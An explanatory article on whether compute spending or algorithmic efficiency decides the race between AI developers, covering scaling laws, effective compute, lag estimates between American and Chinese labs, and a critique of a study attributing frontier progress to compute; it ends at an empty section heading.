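# Does spending on compute beat efficiency in AI competition, and what follows for the race?

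## What are the two strategies, and what would winning mean?

Companies that build general-purpose AI models compete largely on capability, which they can raise in two ways. They can use more compute, the computing power needed to train, test and run a model, or they can use compute more efficiently, with better algorithms or data that yield a better model from the same chips. Every serious developer does both, but developers differ enormously in how much compute they have, so it is possible to ask which strategy decides who is ahead.

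Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, according to figures that Epoch AI, an AI research group, compiled from press reports. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), published their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Scaled up to a full year, their combined spending on compute was about $620 million, roughly an eleventh of Anthropic's. The gap in results is much narrower. The strongest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models.

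The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any model has reached at a given time, and a follower's lag is the number of months since the frontier was at the follower's current level. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), calls developers with frontier-scale compute "compute-rich" and those with around a tenth of it "compute-poor". The puzzle is why compute-poor developers trail the frontier by months rather than years.

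### What developers do with compute

Researchers count compute in operations or in chips. An operation, called a FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb that training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token of training text. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a word or a piece of one. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

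Ch们 are a more convenient measure of a company's total computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia processor. The median estimates for Google DeepMind and Anthropic are 1.6 million and 1.2 million, with wide margins of error.

The company uses that stock in three ways. The final training run produces the model that the company releases. Experiments come before it and include smaller trial runs, tests of new methods, and models that are never released. Inference means running finished models, mostly to serve users, and it took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

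Final training runs take a small share of AI developers' spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that they took about 10% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on such compute in 2024, 23% of MiniMax's spending and 12% of Z.ai's. Their share of the operations performed is probably higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. A rough calculation for Anthropic still suggests a small share. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as reported in Chinese by IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. At the chip speeds and utilisation rates that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training, all the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could have finished a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three to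 seven days.

A compute-rich developer can try many more ideas than its rivals. But as Denain and Wu point out, a competitor that learns which ideas worked could skip much of the exploration and copy the result for a fraction of the original cost. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs is consistent with this, but Z.ai's share is not, so the accounts alone don't show how much followers save.

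### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to the compute, parameters and data that went into it. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with enough data and a model of the right size for the budget, performance followed

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is training compute, C₀ is a constant, and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%, so a developer would need about a million times the compute to halve it.

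Each equal step in performance thus requires a multiple of all the compute used before, which seems to make a lead expensive to buy. This is somewhat encouraging for followers, because a developer with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods ends up with a loss 12% higher. Whether that is a little or a lot depends on what models can do at each level of loss, which the formula does not cover.

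It also describes particular experiments. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a general version in which the loss cannot fall below a floor, and treats the slope as a local, empirical quantity that changes between training regimes.

Loss is no longer a reliable guide to capability. Large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a trained model improves by trial and error on tasks such as coding, can make a model much more capable without changing its original loss. In figures from Kaplan reported by IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, but o1 scores 142.5 on a composite capability index and GPT-4o scores 127. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than the later o3 but scores 12 points worse. So a scaling law for pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, describes only part of what a developer gets from its compute.

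### Software progress and effective compute

Software progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Better algorithms contribute to it, and so does better data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of it. The usual way to put software and hardware on one scale is effective compute:

E = A × C

where C is physical training compute and A is the efficiency gained from software progress, relative to some starting point.

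Suppose a leader trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and a follower with 10²⁵, and both start with A = 1. The follower then finds a design that is 2.5 times as efficient. (Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, claims about that gain for its Kimi K3 model over the previous generation, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*.) The follower's effective compute rises to 2.5 × 10²⁵, and the gap shrinks from tenfold to fourfold. If the leader adopts the same design, its effective compute rises to 2.5 × 10²⁶ and the gap is tenfold again. By Ho's test, an efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps the compute-poor more than the compute-rich.

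The same equation converts a compute gap into a time lag. If effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year, a developer with the same methods and a tenth of the chips is one year behind. Epoch AI's best guess for software progress alone is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold, and growth in physical compute adds to that. But for a tenfold gap to produce a lag of only four months, effective compute would have to grow a thousandfold a year, which nobody believes it does. Either the followers get more out of each chip than the leaders do, perhaps by using the leaders' work, or the gap in the training runs that matter is smaller than the gap in spending, or the benchmarks overstate the followers' abilities. The equation may also be too simple, because it assumes A is the same at every scale of training.

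### The case for each strategy

The compute-centric view goes back to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton reviewed seventy years of AI research and argued that general methods that can use ever more computation, above all search and learning, had repeatedly beaten methods built on researchers' own knowledge of a field. In chess, massive search on special hardware defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. General methods also prevailed in speech recognition, computer vision and, two decades after chess, Go.

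Sutton's essay assumes that computation gets cheaper for everybody, and it does not claim that the biggest buyer of chips will win. In its examples, the people who lose are those who chose other approaches over general methods, whatever their budgets. A small company that trains a general method with as much compute as it can afford is following Sutton's advice.

The scaling-law papers connected this to spending. Kaplan and colleagues saw the same smooth trends over more than seven orders of magnitude. With the number of parameters fixed, the loss varied by only a few percent across a wide range of network depths and widths. If scale improves models reliably and design changes add so little, money spent on scale has a predictable return. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis applied this thinking to Chinese developers, which it called "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier",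 as quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Ho makes the more guarded claim that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and that efficiency probably cannot make up for having a tenth of the compute.

The efficiency-centric view gained force in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, four months after OpenAI had announced its first model of that kind. Nvidia's shares fell by almost 20% a few days later, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. Part of the argument for this view is that small developers lose less money on a failed training run, so they can risk trying unusual designs, while companies whose runs are many times larger have reason to stay with proven ones. Ho accepts this point but doubts that it outweighs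 the leaders' advantage in experiments and talent.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived the dispute within days of SemiAnalysis's verdict. Moonshot has roughly 300 employees, and early assessments rated the model on par with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but behind the best American models. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, concluded that "a small lab with taste can compress the compute needed" for a frontier model, even if it cannot afford to serve one. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, agreed that a talented team had made up for much of the deficit but added, according to The Decoder, that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. If so, some of the apparent efficiency is due to uncounted compute.

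The two strategies are hard to separate even in the work that each side cites. For example, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) studied how to spend compute and produced a gain in efficiency. It corrected the first scaling laws, by Kaplan and colleagues, which implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model more than five times larger and less than double the training data. Based on more than 400 training runs, the paper recommended growing both equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. It tested this advice with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that used the same training compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests and was far cheaper to run.

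The dispute that remains is whether compute or efficiency explains why some developers are ahead of others. If compute does, developers with more of it should generally have more capable models, and the others should fall further behind as the compute gap widens. If efficiency does, well-run small developers should overtake badly run large ones. The record so far does not fully fit either explanation. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts five companies that have been able to spend billions on a cutting-edge model and describes three of them as not getting success for their money. But the two that are succeeding, OpenAI and Anthropic, also had billions to spend. And in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, admitted he was surprised that the leading closed developers had not extended their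 lead over open models, given how much more compute they have.

### Four meanings of winning

Winning can mean holding the frontier, and in this sense the compute-rich are winning. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the index that the engineer Sebastian Raschka tracks, and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, according to HeadTopics' Japanese report *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. The choice of test matters, though. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that the earlier Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their own benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

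Winning can also mean offering the cheapest model at a given capability. Efficiency matters more by this measure, and the ranking looks different. According to Mozilla figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the best open models in September 2026 scored within two or three points of closed rivals on one widely used index, at 30 to 60% of the price. Those prices are per token, so a model that uses more tokens per task loses some of the advantage. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per completed task, only about 10% less than the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

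Revenue and users give a third ranking. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $105 billion a year by August 2026. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much AI revenue, according to its *Leading AI companies*. The most used models don't necessarily earn the most. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight, but closed providers had taken 96% of the revenue there in mid-2025, as Tom's Hardware notes. OpenRouter is a small and unrepresentative part of the market, but the split between usage and revenue matters because revenue pays for the next round of chips. A follower that wins users with low prices can reduce the leaders' income without earning enough to match their compute.

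Governments and some developers care most about a lasting strategic lead, one that rivals cannot close by copying. A lead of a few months at the frontier is worth much more if it compounds, and AI research done by AI is the most likely way it would. Compute-rich developers can run more copies of better models on their own research, so Ho expects the capability gap could widen even if the compute gap stays fixed. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR attributed much of the change to AI. But a lead compounds only if followers speed up less than the leader, and METR's estimate covers only Anthropic.

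## If methods improve for everyone, does a developer with less compute catch up?

A developer with less compute does not catch up if every developer gets the same benefit from a better method. A follower can soon train the model that the leader has today, but by then the leader has used the same method to train a better one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) sets out a simple model of this process.

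### Access and performance

The model starts with a developer that invests i dollars in training compute. Hardware price performance, f_h, converts the dollars into a budget of operations. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts the operations into performance, p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here is a direct measurement, such as loss. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as solving coding problems, and the developer gets it once performance passes some threshold. Each year, a given sum buys more computing operations, and a given number of operations yields a better model.

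Training costs fall quickly when chips and algorithms improve together. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years and that better algorithms halved the operations needed for this task about every nine months. Together, those rates would cut the cost about 160-fold over four years, not far from the actual 200-fold fall.

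The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less investment over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys higher performance over time. On a graph of performance against investment, these effects are the same movement of the curve, seen as a shift to the left for access and upwards for performance. If all developers are on that curve, none of them can have the access effect without the others having the performance effect.

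Pilz and colleagues follow a "Capability X" as it spreads from a large investor to a company with a moderate budget and finally to an individual or a small research group. They give no amounts, so suppose the three budgets are fixed at $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million. Suppose also that X would cost $10 billion at the start and that each round of progress makes a dollar ten times as productive.

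| Round | Cost of training X | Who can afford it | Largest budget as a multiple of that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | Nobody | 0.1 |
| 1 | $1 billion | The largest developer | 1 |
| 2 | $100 million | The largest and the middle one | 10 |
| 3 | $10 million | All three | 100 |

By round 3 the smallest developer has X, but the largest can now spend a hundred times the cost of X on a single model. At recent rates each round would take about a year and a half. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If software progress is also threefold a year, a common estimate, the two together make a dollar about 4.5 times as productive each year.

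The gap between any two of these developers stays the same throughout, because the shared efficiency A cancels when one developer's effective compute is divided by the other's:

E_leader / E_follower = (A × C_leader) / (A × C_follower) = C_leader / C_follower

A tenfold gap remains tenfold, however large A becomes.

The difference in performance between two developers can change even if the ratio of their compute stays constant. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, a developer with a tenth of the leader's effective compute always has a loss about 12% higher. As the leader's loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the difference shrinks from 0.24 to 0.18. Pilz and colleagues accept that the leader's advantage would shrink if returns diminished fast enough. But a small difference in loss can matter a great deal if it separates a model that can do a job from one that can't.

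### Where the advantage shrinks or grows

The example depends on three assumptions, all of which Pilz and colleagues later relax. The first is that budgets stay constant, but AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, with most of the increase among the largest investors. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. A follower that cannot raise money at this pace falls further behind even if it uses the same methods.

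They also assumed that everyone gets each new method at the same time. Large developers can hire more of the best researchers and have become reluctant to publish their findings. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished methods spread mostly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change companies. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, which probably gives their internal teams cheaper compute, and so a better f_h in addition to a better f_a.

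Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that compute-rich developers can also copy compute-poor ones, especially when the compute-poor release open models. Secrecy therefore helps the leaders in a second way, because a leader that reads its followers' papers and publishes little gets their improvements as well as its own.

The last assumption is that developers have only the models they train themselves. In practice, followers can also pay to use a leader's model or download one whose parameters are public, such as Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, which helps them. They can also train on a stronger model's outputs, but this is harder to fit into a framework where all developers share the same curve.

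Performance ceilings also help followers. Classifiers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times more compute has almost nothing left to gain on that task. Once the leader reaches a ceiling, it no longer benefits from the performance effect, while the access effect continues to bring others up to the same level. A ceiling may also be practical. If a voice-controlled device only has to recognise a fixed set of commands, recognising rare words better doesn't make it more useful. Ceilings could therefore let a follower catch up on particular tasks, but the leader may still have an advantage on harder ones.

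A developer can lose its performance advantage and still keep its market. Pilz and colleagues describe winner-takes-all effects, in which an early leader uses its position to lock customers in. Their example was Google, which was building its chatbot into its search engine and office software. Customers who rely on these combined products may stay even when a competitor's model is equally good. Early profits can also pay for economies of scale that a later entrant can't match.

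In zero-sum uses, by contrast, a very small advantage in performance may be enough to win. A trading firm whose algorithm is marginally faster can take the profit from a price discrepancy before its competitors do, and a lawyer's argument only has to be better than the opponent's. A tenfold compute advantage may therefore matter a great deal for trading shares but hardly at all for reading handwritten digits.

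### Converting a compute gap into months

Pilz and colleagues drew their curves to illustrate the idea and made no claim about the slopes. Their model therefore gives the order in which developers reach a capability but not the time between them. To get the time, let the leader's effective compute grow by a factor of G each year, and let the follower have 1/R of it at every moment. If the leader starts at E₀, then after t years

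E_leader(t) = E₀ × Gᵗ
E_follower(t) = E₀ × Gᵗ / R

If the lag is τ years, then E_follower(t) = E_leader(t − τ). Substituting gives G^τ = R, and therefore

τ = ln(R) / ln(G)

For example, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Putting R = 16 and τ = 13/12 into the formula gives a G of about 13. At that rate, a tenfold gap in compute gives a lead of about 11 months. If G fell to 4, the sixteenfold gap would give a lead of 24 months.

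These figures are illustrative. They assume that both sides are equally efficient, that effective compute grows equally fast on both sides, and that a sixteenfold gap in total compute becomes a sixteenfold gap in the training runs that matter. The G of 13 was calculated from the 13 months, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

That number is still plausible. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how long it takes for the compute needed for a given result to halve: 8, 7.5 and 6 months. These correspond to yearly software gains of about three- to fourfold. Multiplying them by five gives a G of 14 to 20.

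Software progress could be considerably faster or slower than that. Across the range around Ho's best guess of tenfold, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and with physical compute growing fivefold, the formula gives:

| Software progress per year | G | Lag for a tenfold gap | Lag for a sixteenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10 | 12 months | 14 months |
| 3× | 15 | 10 months | 12 months |
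| 10× | 50 | 7 months | 9 months |
| 50× | 250 | 5 months | 6 months |

The uncertainty about software is enormous, but the lag varies only by a factor of a little over two because the formula takes logarithms. For the same reason, extending a lead is expensive. At a G of 13, a leader that doubles its compute relative to a follower gains only about three months. A follower facing a sixteenfold gap needs four times as many chips to halve its lag, since 4 is the square root of 16. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* uses this equivalence to explain how much Chinese developers gain if training on American models' outputs closes half of the gap.

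The training compute needed to match an existing capability may be falling faster than any of this suggests. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, estimates that it falls 16-fold a year at the median across capability levels, and about 60-fold by a weighted average. If a follower's compute also grows fivefold a year, those rates would shorten the lag caused by a sixteenfold compute gap to between six and eight months. But if a method saves more compute for a developer repeating an old result than for one attempting a new result, the follower's efficiency rises faster than the leader's, and the formula's assumption that both share the same A fails.

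G could also fall. The five AI developers with the most resources probably have less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Their compute can grow faster than the total supply of chips for a while, as they take a larger share of it, but not indefinitely. It is uncertain how much a slowdown in compute growth would slow the growth of capability, because new methods could continue to arrive at the old rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the more pessimistic case. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, and concludes that time horizon grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of research and development compute. On that assumption, halving the growth rate of compute would double the time between any two levels of capability, so a 13-month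 lag would become 26 months.

The lag would be longer because progress had slowed, not because the leader's advantage had grown. A sixteenfold advantage in effective compute is the same size whether the leader built it up in one year or two. Comparing lags from different periods can therefore mislead. A follower that has slipped from six months behind to nine may be no further behind in capability if the frontier has slowed down.

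Nor is the lag always the time that a follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. With equal growth on both sides the two are identical. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates them by giving the follower two sources of progress:

follower's progress per month = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the frontier. In Gan's example δ is about 0.11, so diffusion closes about 11% of the capability gap each month. The follower begins six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower takes 12 months to catch up rather than six, because it has less left to learn as the gap narrows. Gan chose these numbers to fit a scenario rather than measuring them, but the mechanism applies whenever followers depend heavily on the leader's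 work.

Diffusion could also explain why followers neither catch up nor fall further and further behind. If both developers' own research proceeded at constant speeds, then under Gan's equation the gap between them would stabilize where the knowledge flowing to the follower exactly made up for its slower research. A developer with much less compute could then trail by a modest and fairly steady amount.

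### Whether efficiency reduces spending on compute

A few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Epoch AI argued in an essay that more efficient methods were likely to increase spending. When R1 came out, many commentators had expected such methods to reduce the demand for chips, which would make the leaders' advantage in compute matter less with every new method.

Others had made a similar argument from the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient use of a resource sometimes increases its total consumption. The essay accepts their conclusion but not the analogy, because no economic law determines whether greater efficiency will increase total consumption in AI. Most studies of modern energy markets find that extra demand offsets only part of the saving. More efficient use of water has often increased consumption, but better fuel economy in cars has mostly just reduced costs.

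The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to something when it becomes relatively cheaper. In the simplest case, where this elasticity is a constant σ and p is the price of AI relative to other goods, spending on AI relative to spending on everything else is proportional to

p^(1 − σ)

If the price halves and σ is 2, relative spending doubles. If σ is 0.5, relative spending falls by almost 30%, because customers get most of what they wanted for less money and have little use for more.

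There are two reasons to think AI is currently in the first situation. Better methods raise the performance a developer can expect from a large training run, which makes the run a better investment. They also make AI services cheaper and better, so customers use them for work that people or other tools did before. The main innovations in V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, should improve performance even at unprecedented scales, so they gave the largest developers a reason to train larger models. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, mostly widens access and gives them much less reason to do so.

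Spending has risen alongside efficiency. The essay puts the increase in spending on AI compute at more than a thousandfold, over a period when the compute needed for a given level of pre-training performance fell by a factor of about three each year. So greater efficiency doesn't have to reduce spending, though these figures don't show how much developers would have spent if methods hadn't improved. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), by June 2026 the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release, and demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

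The history of ordinary computers suggests how this could end. The inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. For decades spending rose as the price fell, from a negligible share of American GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. The share declined after the dot-com crash and was about 0.6% when the essay appeared. One possible reason is saturation, since a person who already has a good phone gains little from a second one. If AI stalled at roughly the level of a chatbot for routine tasks, and nearly everyone already had one, a method that halved the compute per answer would mainly reduce the number of chips in use.

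The essay considers this less likely because AI might eventually replace human labour across the economy. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, a hundred times the share that goes to computing hardware, so spending could rise a long way before reaching the same limit. The replacement of labour is a forecast about future capabilities, and a reader who doubts it has good reason to expect saturation earlier.

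When a new method makes larger training runs worthwhile, a company that can raise tens of billions of dollars can expand its runs at once, while one that can't gets only the efficiency gain. The compute ratio R then grows even though both companies had the method from the start. In a saturated market, by contrast, the leader would have little reason to buy more compute, and a follower with a tenth of its chips might serve most customers about as well.

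## How much of the progress at the frontier has come from more compute?

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) attributes 80 to 90% of frontier performance to training compute. This is the most direct evidence for the compute-centric view, but it depends on a figure for GPT-4.5's training compute that is probably about ten times too high. When the same method is used with lower figures, compute still accounts for most of the improvement, though no longer all of it.

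### The "secret sauce" study

The three MIT researchers gathered data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most are open-weight models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, and only 122 come from the ten developers that the study treats as major. The researchers calculated each model's training compute with the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. They measured performance by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, adjusted for random guessing. Then they fitted this equation:

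ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

y is the score as a fraction, and C is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to 69%. The period term is the same for all models released in the same period, of which there are three, so it captures methods that spread through the whole field. The developer term captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better than expected from their compute, which is the "secret sauce" in the paper's title. The model term is what remains for each model.

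Dividing a term by 0.79 and raising ten to the result converts it into a multiple of compute. The period term for July 2024 to March 2025 is 0.69, so shared progress since the first period (which ended in September 2023) was worth about 7.5 times the compute. Developers differ by more than that. Nvidia and Microsoft got about 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Among models from the same company, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

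Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and almost half remains unexplained. The much higher figure for the frontier comes from two models. Meta's Llama 2 70B had the highest score of the first period, 30%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the highest of the last, 85%. By the study's figures, training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between them. The improvement of 2.5 in log-odds breaks down as follows (the parts are rounded):

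| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |

Compute alone would thus have produced more than the whole gain, and GPT-4.5 performed worse than expected for its compute. Taking each model separately, the study attributes 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. It concludes that the frontier is becoming more dependent on compute.

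### Checking the compute figures

OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5. The study took its figures for the large closed models from LifeArchitect, a website where the analyst Alan D. Thompson publishes estimates. Some estimates have held up well. Thompson put Grok-3 at 3 trillion parameters, and the head of xAI, its developer, later gave the same number. But compute also depends on the number of training tokens and on how many parameters the model uses for each token.

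The study's appendix lists GPT-4.5's training compute as 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI estimates 6.4 × 10²⁵, which it inferred from benchmark scores using a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Using Epoch's estimate to check the study's figure is somewhat circular, because the method assumes a relation between compute and scores.

The hardware gives a better estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. To estimate OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that the training cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the usual 16-bit format. At 40% of that speed, a typical rate, the run would have taken between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the largest cluster running for the longest time at full speed would have reached only 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

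Other evidence supports this. Grok-3, released in the same month as GPT-4.5, is the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, even GPT-5 would have needed only about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the growth of earlier GPT generations.

With the study's slope of 0.79 held constant, a lower figure reduces the part of the improvement that compute explains:

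| Estimate for GPT-4.5 | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth since Llama 2 70B | Share of the improvement due to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 4 × 10²⁷ | 5,000× | 115% |
| Hardware, high | 5.7 × 10²⁶ | 720× | 89% |
| Hardware, low | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 160× | 68% |
| Benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 80× | 59% |

The claim that the frontier is becoming more dependent on compute is weakened more. The published coefficients reproduce the shares of 77% and 88% if scaling is measured from a tiny model trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP. With that same starting point, the lower estimates give GPT-4.5 a share of 72 to 80%, about the same as Llama 2 70B's.

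Because the LifeArchitect figures are uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without them. The last top model is then DeepSeek V3, and compute still makes the largest contribution. But the appendix lists V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the formula gives for all of its 671 billion parameters. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token, so its training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, an eighteenth of the listed amount. With that correction, compute explains about a quarter of V3's improvement over Llama 2 70B instead of four fifths. A proper test would correct every mixture-of-experts model in the data and refit the equation, which might produce a steeper slope and restore some of compute's contribution.

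Starting from Llama 2 70B also exaggerates the growth in compute. GPT-4 came out four months before Llama 2 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training, about 26 times as much as Llama 2 70B. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, training compute grew between 3-fold and 27-fold on Epoch AI's figures. The improvement in score would also be smaller from GPT-4, so compute's share of the progress could rise or fall.

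The slope may be wrong for the frontier as well. When the researchers looked only at the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute added 0.47 to the log-odds rather than 0.79, and shared progress was worth about a 50-fold increase in compute rather than 7.5-fold. These numbers are rough because they come from 61 models, and the slope would also look flatter if the compute estimates for the largest models were too high. But these models are the closest to the frontier, and methods seem to have contributed much more to their progress than the headline result implies.

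The data also stop early, and the researchers left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. When they included these models, frontier progress depended less on scale, but compute was still the largest factor. They also repeated the analysis on a mathematics test and got results similar to those on MMLU-Pro. Compute accounted for 73 to 75% of frontier performance on the mathematics test, and the shared efficiency gain was 11-fold.

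### How fast does software improve?

The shared gain from software was 7.5-fold between the middles of the first and last periods, which are 19.5 months apart. That is about 3.5-fold a year, a typical estimate of software progress. The study attributes so much of the progress to compute mainly because its two top models differ 5,000-fold in compute, whereas Epoch AI's figure of fivefold growth a year implies a difference of about 14-fold over the same time.

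Ho at Epoch AI based the best guess of 10-fold a year on a review of published estimates, whose central values range from 3-fold to 20-fold. One 2025 paper that Ho co-wrote got about 6-fold, 10-fold and 20-fold from three different methods.

The simplest method picks a level of capability and tracks the smallest amount of training compute that has reached it. This requires few assumptions, but the trend often rests on only a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that monthly gain to a full year gives 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

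Statistical models use more of the data but rely on stronger assumptions. Ho and colleagues used one in 2024 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given pre-training loss fell by a factor of three each year. Higher estimates mostly come from benchmark scores, which also reflect some of the gains from post-training, when developers refine a pre-trained model. No method fully captures those gains, because developers publish little about how much compute they use for post-training. Benchmarks can also exaggerate progress, because developers can train models to do well on particular tests.

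The 2024 paper assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this could distort the result. In a simplified version that considers only the amount of training data, D, the paper's equation for the loss L in year Y is

ln L = constant − β × ln D − β_year × Y

and the rate of software progress is β_year / β. Suppose that the developers with the best methods also use the most data. The equation then credits their low losses to the data, β comes out too high, and software progress looks slower than it is. If good methods instead let a developer get by with less data, the error is in the other direction. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when the correlation between methods and data was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5.

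Some evidence suggests that the 2024 estimate is too high. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04, so the paper may overstate the growth rate by a factor of about nine. If that applied to the whole estimate, a threefold annual gain would shrink to 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two values could differ for many other reasons, but Ho accepts that it is potentially devastating.

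The "secret sauce" study has less of this problem because its developer terms account for lasting differences between companies, but they don't account for a company's choice of which ideas to scale up. A developer that tests ten designs on small models and gives the best one the largest run will have a large model that is also unusually well designed. The regression then attributes part of the gain from the better design to compute.

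### The case for better data

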